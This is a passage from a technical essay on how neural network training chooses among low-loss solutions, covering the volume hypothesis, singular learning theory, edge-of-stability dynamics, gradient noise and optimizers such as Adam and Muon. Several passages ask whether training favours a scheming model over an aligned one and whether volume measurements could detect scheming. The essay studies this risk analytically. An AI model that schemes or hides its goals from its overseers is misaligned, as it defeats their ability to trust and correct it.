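Their basin version allows for this. The optimizer can distribute solutions unfairly within a basin, as long as the total probability of each low-loss basin is proportional to its volume. They also propose a version that compares any two sets of low-loss networks, A and B:

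log [P(A) / P(B)] = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio)

The volume ratio is how much larger A is than B before training. The density ratio is how much more densely trained networks fill A than B, and it includes the optimizer's entire contribution. The hypothesis is that the volume ratio is still the larger of the two at the end of training.

Whether the optimizer's effect is secondary depends on how much the solutions differ in volume. Suppose solution A has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of solution B, and the optimizer is a million times as likely, per unit of volume, to end in B. Training will still practically always end in A. But if A has only 1,000 times the volume, the same optimizer is 1,000 times as likely to end in B. An optimizer effect too small to change whether networks generalize or memorize could therefore decide between two solutions of similar volume. The 20-bit advantage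 in the earlier example corresponds to a volume ratio of only about a million.

Scherlis and Belrose also estimated the volume around particular trained networks. Their method starts at the trained parameters, moves in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, and records the distance. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the size of the region where the network behaves nearly the same. In most random directions the predictions change quickly, but most of the volume lies along a few flat directions, where they change slowly, so the simplest form of this estimate is far too small. They improved it by using the records of gradient size that Adam keeps during training to sample flat directions more often.

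For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of drawing such a network at random is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter, which is more than the 32 or fewer that computers normally use to store one. The true description length may be much lower, because their method tends to underestimate volume by an unknown amount.

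Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose used Goldstein and colleagues' method to train an image classifier to do badly on held-out examples. By the end of training, its volume was smaller than that of a normally trained classifier. The difference appeared even on training images that the two networks classified equally well. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such measurements could eventually help detect scheming. The result supports the hypothesis's claim that bad solutions take up less volume, but it does not test the claim that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume.

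Scherlis and Belrose also suggest a reason why the update rule might matter. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam roughly approximate natural gradient descent, which measures the length of a step by how much the network's outputs change instead of how far its parameters move. By that measure, a huge region of parameters that all compute the same simple function is no bigger than a point. Such an optimizer would therefore benefit less from simple functions taking up so much parameter space. They offer this as a possible explanation of why adaptive optimizers often generalize worse than SGD. It is a conjecture, and it fits poorly with Mingard and colleagues' finding that Adam also follows the Bayesian probabilities closely. If the conjecture is right, volume matters less for models trained with Adam than for those trained with SGD.

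### Free energy

Singular learning theory describes more exactly how volume competes with loss. Around a solution is a region of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. In the two earlier examples, λ is 1 for the loss a² + b² and, as Levine shows, ½ for a²b², whose region shrinks much more slowly. An ordinary bowl-shaped valley in d dimensions has λ = d/2. The coefficient is lower when some changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged, so 2λ acts as a count of the parameters that matter.

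Now consider a Bayesian learner with n training examples. It weights each parameter setting by e^(−nL), where L is the average loss per example. Differences in L much smaller than 1/n hardly affect this weight. The total weight of a solution and its surroundings is therefore about e^(−nL) times the volume of the region where the loss is within 1/n of the solution's, which is about n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

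F ≈ nL + λ log n

The learner favours solutions with low free energy. The statistician Sumio Watanabe proved the precise form of this result, which has further, smaller terms.

Suppose a complex solution's loss is 0.001 lower than a simple one's, and its λ is 50 higher. With n examples, the complex solution gains 0.001n from its better fit and loses 50 log n (natural log). At 100,000 examples, it gains 100 and loses about 576, so the odds favor the simple solution by more than 10²⁰⁰ to one. The two sides balance at about 670,000 examples. At a million, the complex solution gains 1,000 and loses about 691, so the odds favor it by more than 10¹³⁰ to one. Adding data has moved almost all of the learner's probability from the simple solution to the complex one, although the difference between their losses has not changed.

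If two solutions fit equally well, as an aligned model and a schemer might, the loss term cancels and the odds in favour of the simpler one are about n^Δλ, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference between the solutions' learning coefficients. With a million examples, a difference of just 1 gives odds of a million to one, about the same as the 20-bit advantage. With a trillion examples, the same difference gives a 40-bit advantage. More data would therefore strengthen the preference for the solution with the lower λ, which may not be the aligned one. Levine notes that nothing in the theory favours the intended behaviour over a shortcut that matches it on the training data. A low λ is also not the same as a short description of the model's goal.

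### From Bayesian learning to SGD

All of this is exact only for a Bayesian learner, and Levine describes its connection with gradient descent as an open problem.

Part of the difficulty is that the noise in SGD's gradients varies with direction and with position in parameter space. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics, a standard method of Bayesian sampling, if the noise were uniform in both respects. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes SGD's behavior near an optimum. With a constant step size, SGD moves toward an optimum and then bounces around near it, and with suitable settings the points it visits approximate the Bayesian posterior there. But that analysis assumes a bowl-shaped valley, and the valleys of neural networks usually have a different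 shape, which is why singular learning theory exists.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to do without this assumption. They treat the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, like water seeping through rock. The pores are the regions of low loss. The learning coefficient describes how much pore space there is near a given point, and a second number, the spectral dimension, describes how much of it SGD can reach in a given time. If SGD settles into a steady state in some region, the probability density of finding it at parameters θ there is proportional to

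e^(−γL(θ)/D)

where γ is a constant and D measures how easily SGD moves around that region. This looks like a Bayesian posterior with the influence of the data turned up or down, depending on D. On this account SGD is roughly Bayesian, but it is biased by how accessible different solutions are.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested this by training many identical small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then grouping the solutions into clusters. SGD strongly favoured one cluster, more than an approximate Bayesian sampler did. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions over clusters nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (a measure of how far apart two distributions are). This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the correction depends on a length scale they chose by checking how well different values made the theory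 fit the SGD results.

Their theory also assumes large batches, small learning rates and a steady state, and they say it does not fully cover Adam. Even if it holds more widely, it only partly supports the view that the optimizer hardly matters. Accessibility depends on how the optimizer moves, so two optimizers could reach the same basins with different probabilities.

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, reach a related conclusion with a different free energy, borrowed from thermodynamics:

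F = U − TS

U is the average training loss, and S is the entropy of the weights, which is larger when SGD wanders over a larger region. The temperature T sets how much the entropy counts relative to the loss. They trained image classifiers at a range of fixed learning rates and found that, at each rate, a single temperature could account for both the loss and the entropy, and that this temperature rose with the learning rate.

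The exception was large networks trained at low learning rates. These networks could fit all their training data, and their temperature fell towards zero, so entropy stopped having an effect and SGD only reduced the loss. They are the networks that the volume hypothesis was meant to explain. A large basin could still attract more training runs at the start, but volume would have no further effect once a run was settling into a solution. Sadrtdinov and colleagues note that many large modern models, by contrast, have too much training data to memorize it all. In the small networks they tested that also couldn't fit all their data, the temperature stayed above zero and depended on the learning rate, so the weight given to volume was partly a result of the optimizer's settings.

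### Finding networks by guessing

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis is to replace training with guessing, drawing random parameters until the network gets every training example right. Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found this way generalize about as well as trained ones.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that this result depended on a poor choice of starting weights. They compared 2,000 guessed and 2,000 trained networks at telling handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training images. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used, average test accuracy was 82.8% for guessing and 83.6% for SGD. With standard starting weights, guessing did no better, but SGD reached 96.3%.

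The reason is that large starting weights produce large outputs. By the time such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss and gradients are already tiny, so training practically stops. With smaller starting weights, the gradients are still large enough at that point for SGD to keep moving the boundary between the classes away from the training images. The size of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because in these networks multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the classification.

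This also casts some doubt on the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found, since most of their runs stopped as soon as training accuracy was perfect. Networks stopped that early may resemble random ones more than fully trained networks do. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. Solutions that generalize as well as SGD's must therefore make up only a small part of the volume of solutions that fit those 16 images.

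They also separated some effects of the architecture from those of the optimizer. Making networks wider improved the results of SGD but not of guessing, so the benefit of width came from the optimizer. Making them deeper worsened the results of guessing, and either worsened those of SGD too or made little difference to them. They attribute this effect to the architecture.

Guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. Coin flips would get 32 two-way labels right about once in four billion tries, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. Many bad solutions still fit so little data, which makes this a hard test for the volume hypothesis.

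Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, went up to 600 examples with a method from statistical physics. Each weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was finite, about 2^76,000 for the smallest. Their algorithm moves among these networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and records the training and test accuracy of each network it visits. Each visit to a combination of accuracies adds to a penalty that makes the algorithm less likely to return to that combination. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the penalties show how many networks have each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

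The researchers could then read off the test accuracy of a typical network that fits all the training data. The table compares this with the average accuracy of networks trained on small batches to classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten categories. Each cell gives the accuracy of random networks, then that of trained networks, with the difference in percentage points in brackets.

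| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 (27.4) | 66.6 / 78.3 (11.7) | 75.0 / 81.7 (6.7) |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 (16.7) | 70.5 / 77.0 (6.5) | 72.9 / 80.0 (7.1) |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 (27.1) | 68.7 / 83.6 (14.9) | 77.1 / 87.3 (10.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 56.3 (24.6) | 62.1 / 69.4 (7.3) | 67.3 / 75.7 (8.4) |
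| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 (17.5) | 61.5 / 67.6 (6.1) | 65.6 / 72.4 (6.8) |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 (25.6) | 62.0 / 76.9 (14.9) | 68.1 / 79.8 (11.7) |

The advantage of training shrank sharply between 30 and 300 examples in every case. Between 300 and 600 it shrank further in three cases and grew in the other three, but only by a small amount compared with the variation between training runs. Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who used much more data and often found that typical low-loss networks generalized at least as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues' explanation is that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce, and the architecture's bias becomes more important as data accumulate.

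How much the gap closed depends on how it is measured. For the base network on MNIST, full-batch training led random sampling by 30.2 percentage points of accuracy with 30 examples and 13.5 with 600. But randomly sampled networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. By this ratio, the advantage of full-batch training grew for all three MNIST networks and shrank for all three Fashion-MNIST networks. The gap in percentage points on MNIST narrowed partly because both methods were getting closer to 100%.

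The same experiment suggests how much the details of training can matter. With 600 examples, the base network on MNIST averaged 88.5% after full-batch training and 81.7% after small-batch training. That difference is as large as the one between small-batch training and random sampling. It is only a reason to be cautious about calling the optimizer secondary, because the small-batch results varied a lot and the equivalent difference on Fashion-MNIST was under one point. The experiment also does not compare update rules, since all the trained networks used Adam, adapted to weights of +1 and −1.

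A setup with 600 small pictures and two-valued weights is also very different from a large language model. The trend favours the volume hypothesis, since developers train on far more data, but Pakman and colleagues do not claim to model training at that scale. They also regard simplicity bias as more fundamental than volume. Their reason is that whether a solution generalizes well depends on the choice of test data, while the bias towards simple functions is a property of the network and the way its parameters are drawn.

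The choice of test data matters especially for alignment. Both studies sort networks by accuracy on images much like the training images, so when colour and shape always agree, their counts could not show whether networks that classify by colour occupy more parameter volume than networks that classify by shape.

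## The view that step size and gradient noise decide

On the view that step size and gradient noise decide the outcome, training finds the solutions where a particular optimizer can stay, given those two settings. A solution with a large volume may not qualify, because a low-loss region can be very large and still curve steeply in one direction. One steep direction is enough to make gradient descent leave the region if the step size or the gradient noise is too large for it.

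### Which solutions are stable

As the earlier one-dimensional example showed, each step in a valley with curvature λ multiplies the distance x from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so training can settle there only if λ < 2/η. The behavior changes abruptly at this limit, which is 20 when η = 0.1. At λ = 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, and after 50 steps about half a percent of the original distance remains. At λ = 21, the factor is −1.1, and the distance grows 117-fold in 50 steps.

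With many parameters, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the sharpness alone determines whether a bowl-shaped valley is stable. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) derive this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They also show that the usual form of momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η. With β = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the limit rises from 20 to 38.

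Suppose training could end at either of two solutions with zero loss, one with sharpness 15 and the other with sharpness 30. At η = 0.1 the factors are −0.5 and −2, so only the first solution is stable. At η = 0.05 the sharpness limit is 40, the factors are 0.25 and −0.5, and both solutions are stable. Halving the step size makes a second outcome possible, even though the data, architecture and loss are the same.

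The two solutions may behave identically. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by the product xy of two weights and has the loss ½(xy − 1)² on a single training example. Every pair with xy = 1 fits perfectly and has sharpness x² + y². The pair (3.86, 0.26) has a sharpness of about 15 and (5.47, 0.18) of about 30, but both compute the same function. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, studied losses that depend only on such a product. For a broad class of them, including the usual loss for two-way classification, Gan proved that when gradient descent starts near a minimum slightly too sharp for its step size η, the parameters first move away from it, jumping from side to side, and then drift to a flatter minimum whose sharpness is just below 2/η. In these cases, the step size changes the weights but not the function. A step size can rule out a function or an algorithm only if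 every parameter setting that implements it is too sharp.

### The edge of stability

The limit matters in practice because networks do not stay well below it, as Cohen and colleagues found. When they trained networks with the full-batch gradient, the sharpness tended to keep rising as long as it was below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. When they approximated gradient flow on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the sharpness of one network rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 to stay stable along that whole path.

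At ordinary step sizes, the sharpness reaches the limit during training. In one run with η = 0.01, where the limit is 200, the parameters then began to jump back and forth along the most steeply curved direction, further each time, as the calculation above implies. About 215 steps later the loss rose sharply, but training did not diverge. The loss came down again, and training continued in a regime called the edge of stability, in which the loss fell over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η.

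To check that the step size was holding the sharpness down, the researchers cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to climb and stopped at the new limit. Training can avoid the edge if the steps are small enough, but this is slow. In one comparison, a step size that stayed stable needed 3,700 iterations, while a larger one needed 1,000.

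Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks. This matters for the evidence behind the volume hypothesis, because Mingard and colleagues used very wide networks and tasks with only two classes. Their finding that the optimizer has a secondary effect may hold best where training rarely reaches the stability limit.

Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers a partial explanation that works like bookkeeping. The change in loss at each step depends on the length d of the step and on r, an average of the curvature along it:

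change in loss = −(d²/2η)(2 − ηr)

The loss falls when r is below 2/η and rises when r is above it. Adding up all the steps gives

average r = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss) / (sum of d²)

where longer steps count for more in the average. The loss can fall only so far. If training keeps moving, the sum of d² keeps growing, the last term shrinks, and the average curvature has to approach 2/η. For example, if η = 0.1, the loss falls by 2 in all and the squared steps add up to 4, the average is 19. With very small steps, the sum of d² is only about η times the fall in loss, so the two terms on the right cancel and the curvature can stay low. The argument explains why training must meet the edge if it keeps taking sizeable steps. It does not explain why neural networks have such sharp regions in the first place.

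How well gradient flow describes training therefore depends on the step size. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small image classifiers at step sizes from 10⁻⁷ to 1 with ten optimizers, all versions of SGD with different kinds of memory for past gradients. After they corrected for the longer steps that momentum produces, the loss and sharpness curves of all ten optimizers almost coincided at small step sizes and followed gradient flow. The optimizers differed only near the edge of stability. At the smallest step sizes, sharpness fell during training instead of rising, so progressive sharpening is not universal. Lee and Lee used batches of 4,096 images, which keeps noise low, and did not test update rules such as Adam.

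### Why training does not diverge

An example from Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, has only two parameters and the loss L(x, y) = e^(−x)y². The valley floor is the line y = 0, and the curvature across the valley is 2e^(−x), so the valley widens as x increases. One step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ηe^(−xₜ)yₜ²

yₜ₊₁ = (1 − 2ηe^(−xₜ))yₜ

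Because y is squared in the first equation, x increases on both sides of the valley, and it increases faster when the parameters are farther from the floor. The table follows a run with η = 0.1, where the sharpness limit is 20, from a starting point slightly above that limit.

| Step | y | Curvature across the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 21.0 |
| 1 | −0.110 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 20.5 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 20.2 |
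| 4 | 0.128 | 19.9 |
| 5 | −0.126 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 18.5 |

The jumps grow for four steps, as expected when the curvature is above the limit, but they also carry the parameters into a wider part of the valley. Once the curvature falls below 20, the jumps shrink, and the curvature ends up at about 18.1.

In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) showed that the same thing happens much more generally. Unlike a quadratic loss, a neural network's loss has curvature that varies from place to place, so jumping about can change it. If the parameters are at a distance x from the valley floor along the sharpest direction, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. A step against the gradient therefore also moves the parameters slightly towards lower sharpness.

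Let s be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. To a good approximation,

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηs)xₜ

sₜ₊₁ ≈ sₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²)

α is the rate of progressive sharpening, and β, the squared length of ∇S, measures how strongly oscillation lowers the sharpness. While x is small, the sharpness rises steadily. When s becomes positive, the oscillation grows. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness falls until s is negative and the oscillation dies down. Progressive sharpening then starts the cycle again. The two-parameter example had no progressive sharpening, so its curvature fell once and stayed down.

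Damian and colleagues proved that, under conditions they checked on standard networks, gradient descent stays close to the path of a procedure that reduces the loss while keeping S ≤ 2/η. Their analysis allows only one direction to be at the limit. In practice several usually are, and their interactions are often chaotic.

### The average path

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by ignoring the individual jumps and describing the average path, which they call the central flow. With one direction at the limit, it is

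dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where w is the average position of the parameters and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η while progressive sharpening pushes it up, and that value is 2α/β, the balance point of the cycle above. Below the limit σ² is zero, which leaves ordinary gradient flow. With several directions at the limit, a matrix takes the place of σ². In every case, the average path is that of gradient flow with a ceiling on the sharpness. When the path reaches the ceiling, it continues downhill along it.

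The derivation is informal, but its predictions match experiments well. The parameters of a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) stayed close to the central flow during training, while moving further and further from gradient flow. The loss along the central flow falls steadily, so the short-term rises in the training loss come from the oscillation.

*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) strengthens the case for the idea. It divides the loss into a steep part, which forms a valley, and a part smaller by a factor ε, which drives the parameters along the valley. As ε shrinks, the motion separates into three timescales. The parameters jump across the valley at every step, a cycle of self-stabilization takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. If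 ε is 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. In the limit, the slowest motion is the central flow. Berthier calls the result a conjecture with strong evidence behind it. It assumes that the limiting path stays within the sharpness limit, and both this assumption and the central flow fail for some artificial losses.

Other models keep more detail. *Rod Flow* (2026) follows the midpoint of two successive positions and the distance between them. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, show that averaging Rod Flow over the cycles of self-stabilization gives the central flow, and they also derive central flows for momentum and Adam. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces how the sharpness overshoots the limit when it first reaches it. It also reports that with several directions at the edge, the sharpness in real runs settles somewhat above 2/η, though this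 probably has little effect on the solution.

For full-batch training, then, gradient flow needs one main correction, the ceiling on sharpness. The ceiling excludes solutions that are too sharp. Because it applies throughout training, it can also change the path long before the end, and training may then finish at a solution that gradient flow would not have reached. Arguments that training finds the simplest model, or the one with the most volume, assume that a path to that model stays under the ceiling. Neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith estimates how sharp a schemer or an aligned model would be.

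### Noise as temperature

With a stable step size, full-batch gradient descent comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. SGD usually keeps moving, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Suppose the gradient noise has variance v/B, where B is the batch size. On the loss ½λx², the position x then settles into a random motion in which the noise adds as much variance at each step as the pull of the valley removes:

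variance of x = ηv / (Bλ(2 − ηλ))

If ηλ is much smaller than 2, the variance is close to ηv/(2Bλ). The average loss is ½λ times the variance, or about ηv/(4B), which doesn't depend on the curvature. Similarly, a particle in a bowl in contact with a heat bath has an average potential energy of half the temperature in every direction. So SGD acts as if it had a temperature of ηv/(2B), and doubling the step size has the same effect as halving the batch.

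The claim that SGD finds wide regions because it is "hot" relies on this diffusion approximation, and the temperature that Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured did rise with the learning rate. But the approximation requires steps that are small relative to the curvature. With η = 0.1 and λ = 19, the exact variance is 20 times the approximate one. Like the comparison with Bayesian sampling, the approximation also requires uniform noise and enough time for the motion to reach a steady state. Cohen and colleagues also point out that when the batch is the whole dataset, the noise vanishes and diffusion models of SGD reduce to gradient flow, which describes training at the edge of stability poorly. These models therefore cannot be accurate for every combination of step size and batch size.

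When the noise is not uniform, it can push training in a particular direction. The clearest case is label noise, where experimenters add a new random error to the training labels at every step, so training never settles even after the network has learned the true labels. Suppose the errors have variance σ², the loss is half the squared error, and the network's output changes by k for each unit of movement in some direction. The curvature in that direction is k² and the gradient noise has variance σ²k², so the noise variance is proportional to the curvature.

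Substituting v = σ²λ into the formula above cancels the curvature, so for small steps and a batch of one, the variance of x is about ½ησ² in every direction. The average loss is about ¼ησ²λ, which is higher in narrow valleys. If the valley floor is a continuous line of perfect solutions, the parameters drift along it towards the wider parts, as if the loss included a penalty of ¼ησ² times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Damian and colleagues note that this is essentially the mechanism of self-stabilization, except that noise rather than instability keeps the parameters away from the valley floor.

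Label noise also affects solutions that the stability limit allows. In the earlier model with xy = 1, a step size of 0.1 rules out solutions with a sharpness above 20 but does not affect the choice among the rest. Label noise would keep moving the weights towards (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2, again without changing the function. According to Cohen and colleagues, existing proofs about the average path of SGD apply only in limiting cases, such as very small steps, and only once the loss is close to zero. Developers also do not normally add random errors to their labels, and ordinary gradient noise disappears when a network fits every example exactly.

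### How noise changes the stability limit

Noise also affects which solutions are stable. Suppose that, along one direction, half of the batches have a curvature of 1 and half have a curvature of 29, with the minimum at the same point for all of them. The full loss then has a curvature of 15. At a step size of η = 0.1, full-batch gradient descent halves the distance to the minimum at every step. SGD multiplies the distance by 0.9 or 1.9, depending on the batch. One step of each kind makes the distance 1.71 times as large, so SGD cannot stay at a solution that is comfortably stable for full-batch training, because the curvature varies too much between batches.

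This helps explain why the sharpness stays below 2/η in SGD, at a level that depends on the batch size. In *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple*, Beneventano (2026) argues that the sharpness of the full loss is the wrong thing to measure. Oscillation of the loss doesn't show that training is at a stability limit either, because noise makes the loss oscillate in SGD regardless. In earlier work, Andreyev and Beneventano found that Batch Sharpness, the expected curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, does level off at 2/η. They call this regime the edge of stochastic stability.

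Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain how far below 2/η the ordinary sharpness settles. Noise adds to the oscillation along the sharpest direction, and a larger oscillation pushes the sharpness down harder. The push balances progressive sharpening only when the valley is flat enough to damp the extra oscillation. The gap between 2/η and the resulting sharpness is

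ΔS = ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

where σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, and α and β have the same meaning as before. Since halving the batch roughly doubles the noise variance, a gap of 1 with batches of 256 should become about 2 with batches of 128 and 4 with batches of 64, provided that α and β stay the same. Faster progressive sharpening narrows the gap. Liao and colleagues report that measurements on three kinds of image classifier agree with the formula, though the theory allows only one direction at the edge and requires the noise to be fairly weak.

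Larger steps and smaller batches thus both lead to flatter solutions. It would be natural to suppose that both also lead to simpler ones.

### Large steps and sparse solutions

*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) shows that large steps can make solutions simpler or less simple, depending on the noise. The network in the paper multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Each coefficient is the product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. The step size matters because of this product. If the coefficients were the parameters, SGD and full-batch gradient descent would reach the same solution at any step size for which they converged.

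The main experiment had 30 inputs but only 20 training examples, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fitted the data perfectly. The true rule used only three inputs. A solution that relies on few inputs is called sparse, and it is simple in two of the senses that matter here, since it uses few features and takes little space to write down.

With very small steps, SGD and full-batch gradient descent both behave like gradient flow. Starting from small weights, gradient flow approximately minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which tends to give a sparse solution. In experiments, increasing the step size lowered the test error of SGD with one example per batch but raised the test error of full-batch gradient descent.

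To explain this, Even and colleagues proved that training with larger steps ends almost exactly where gradient flow would have ended from different, smaller starting weights. The larger the gradients for an input's coefficient during training, the smaller its effective starting weights. A coefficient that is a product of two very small weights is hard to increase, so it tends to stay small during training.

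In effect, training penalizes each input in proportion to the size of its coefficient, and it reaches the solution with the lowest total penalty among those that fit the data. When the starting weights have a scale of 0.1, as in the experiment, the base penalty per unit of coefficient is about ln(1/0.1), or 2.3, for every input. Large steps add to this penalty. As an invented example, suppose a sparse solution uses one input with a coefficient of 1, while another solution fits equally well using two other inputs with coefficients of 0.7 each.

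| Training | Surcharge | Cost of the sparse solution | Cost of the other solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small steps | None | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Large steps, one example per batch | 2 on every input | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Large steps, full batch | 2 on the sparse solution's input | 4.3 | 3.2 |

A uniform surcharge leaves the sparse solution cheaper and widens its lead. A surcharge on the relevant input alone makes the other solution cheaper.

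The extra penalties differ because full-batch and single-example gradients differ from the first step. Averaged over the whole dataset, the gradient is large mainly for the inputs that the true rule uses, since chance correlations with the others largely cancel out. The gradient from a single example is noisy for every input, and its typical squared size is about the same for all of them. Full-batch training therefore puts the extra penalty mainly on the inputs the model should use, while SGD spreads it about evenly across all inputs.

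The effect is strongest just below the step size at which training diverges. There, full-batch gradient descent first approaches the sparse solution, but that solution is too sharp for the step size. The three relevant coefficients begin to oscillate and drift towards zero, until training settles at a flatter solution with a sharpness just below the limit for that step size. The flatter solution fits the training data perfectly but is less sparse, so avoiding sharpness makes the learned function less simple here, whereas it did not change the function in the model with xy = 1.

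A single temperature proportional to η/B cannot account for this. It would imply that full-batch training, which has no gradient noise, is identical to gradient flow at every step size. The result reverses because of how the penalty is distributed among the inputs, although the penalty's overall size also grows with η/B in the theory.

Parts of the explanation are less secure than the theorem. The convergence proof covers step sizes only up to a certain bound, and the explanation of training near the edge is informal. The explanation of the surcharges relies on random inputs with error-free labels, and on the observation that the first few steps largely determine the surcharges. The experiment compares only the smallest and largest batch sizes, so it does not show at what batch size between them the effect of larger steps changes sign.

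Still, the result is a problem for any general claim that large steps favour simplicity. In the formula for the 20-bit advantage, b measured how strongly training favours short descriptions. If large networks behaved similarly, a larger step size could raise b when batches are small and lower it when they are very large. One would then have to specify both the step size and the batch size to say whether real training favours a schemer's simple goal more than idealized training does. A diagonal linear network has no goals, so it can only show that such a reversal is possible. Whether step size has this much influence when language models are trained is a separate empirical question.

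The effect of a large step size can also fade as training continues. Tarmoun and colleagues studied linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. Whatever the step size, gradient descent eventually approaches the separating boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples. But large steps can leave the classifier tilted away from that boundary, and on some datasets they increase the tilt before it starts to fade. The tilt never disappears completely in finite time, so the step size can still affect the classifier when training stops.

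### Doing without the noise

Gradient noise may not be necessary for good results, even if it affects which solution training finds. In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, computing the gradient on the whole dataset at every step. Plain full-batch training did clearly worse than SGD. But when they trained for longer, limited the size of very large gradients and added a penalty to the loss, it matched the accuracy of a well-tuned SGD baseline.

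The penalty was on the squared size of small-batch gradients. Earlier theory for small steps had shown that SGD behaves, on average, as if its loss contained such a term. Geiping and colleagues therefore removed the randomness but explicitly added back much of the bias it normally supplies. Their experiment is good evidence that generalization does not require random gradients, but it does not show that the bias is unimportant, since full-batch training needed the penalty to compensate for the lost randomness.

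The experiment also does not test the role of step size, because the full-batch runs still took finite steps and so were still subject to a stability limit. A gradient penalty does not reproduce the effect of that limit. Cohen and colleagues added a similar penalty to gradient flow and found that the modified flow described full-batch training slightly better while training was stable, but failed at the edge of stability.

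Two training methods can reach similar accuracy with different solutions, as full-batch and small-batch training did on Li and colleagues' tinted digits. Full-batch training with an added penalty could match the accuracy of SGD without learning the same feature, and comparing accuracies would not reveal the difference.

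## The view that the update rule decides: SGD, Adam and Muon

Alignment writers often say "SGD" when they mean any process that trains a neural network. But Adam has long been the default optimizer (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026, *To Use or not to Use Muon*). Some developers have recently moved to Muon, for example to train DeepSeek-V4. An SGD step is proportional to the gradient, whereas Adam and Muon discard most of the information about the gradient's size.

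On this view, the update rule affects what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. Pascanu and colleagues even claim that the choice of optimizer changes a model's effective expressivity, meaning the range of functions it can learn in practice. Scherlis and Belrose similarly conjecture that adaptive optimizers benefit less from the large volume of parameter space that simple functions occupy. The best-understood mechanism is the optimizer's effect on the order in which a network learns things.

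### Strong features first

A network with two layers that only multiply by matrices is trained on data containing several features, each of which links a direction in the inputs to a direction in the outputs. A feature's strength in the data, λ, measures how strongly the two directions go together. Its strength in the network, θ, starts near zero and has to grow to λ. If the weights line up with the features, each feature develops independently, and θ is the product of two equal weights, u and v, one from each layer.

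The gradient for u is proportional to v(λ − θ), and the gradient for v to u(λ − θ). Under gradient flow, each weight therefore grows in proportion to the other, and small weights grow slowly. With a suitable unit of time, the product follows

dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

While θ is tiny, it grows exponentially at rate λ. A feature four times as strong has four times the growth rate, so the model can finish learning it before visibly starting on the weaker one, which is called sequential learning.

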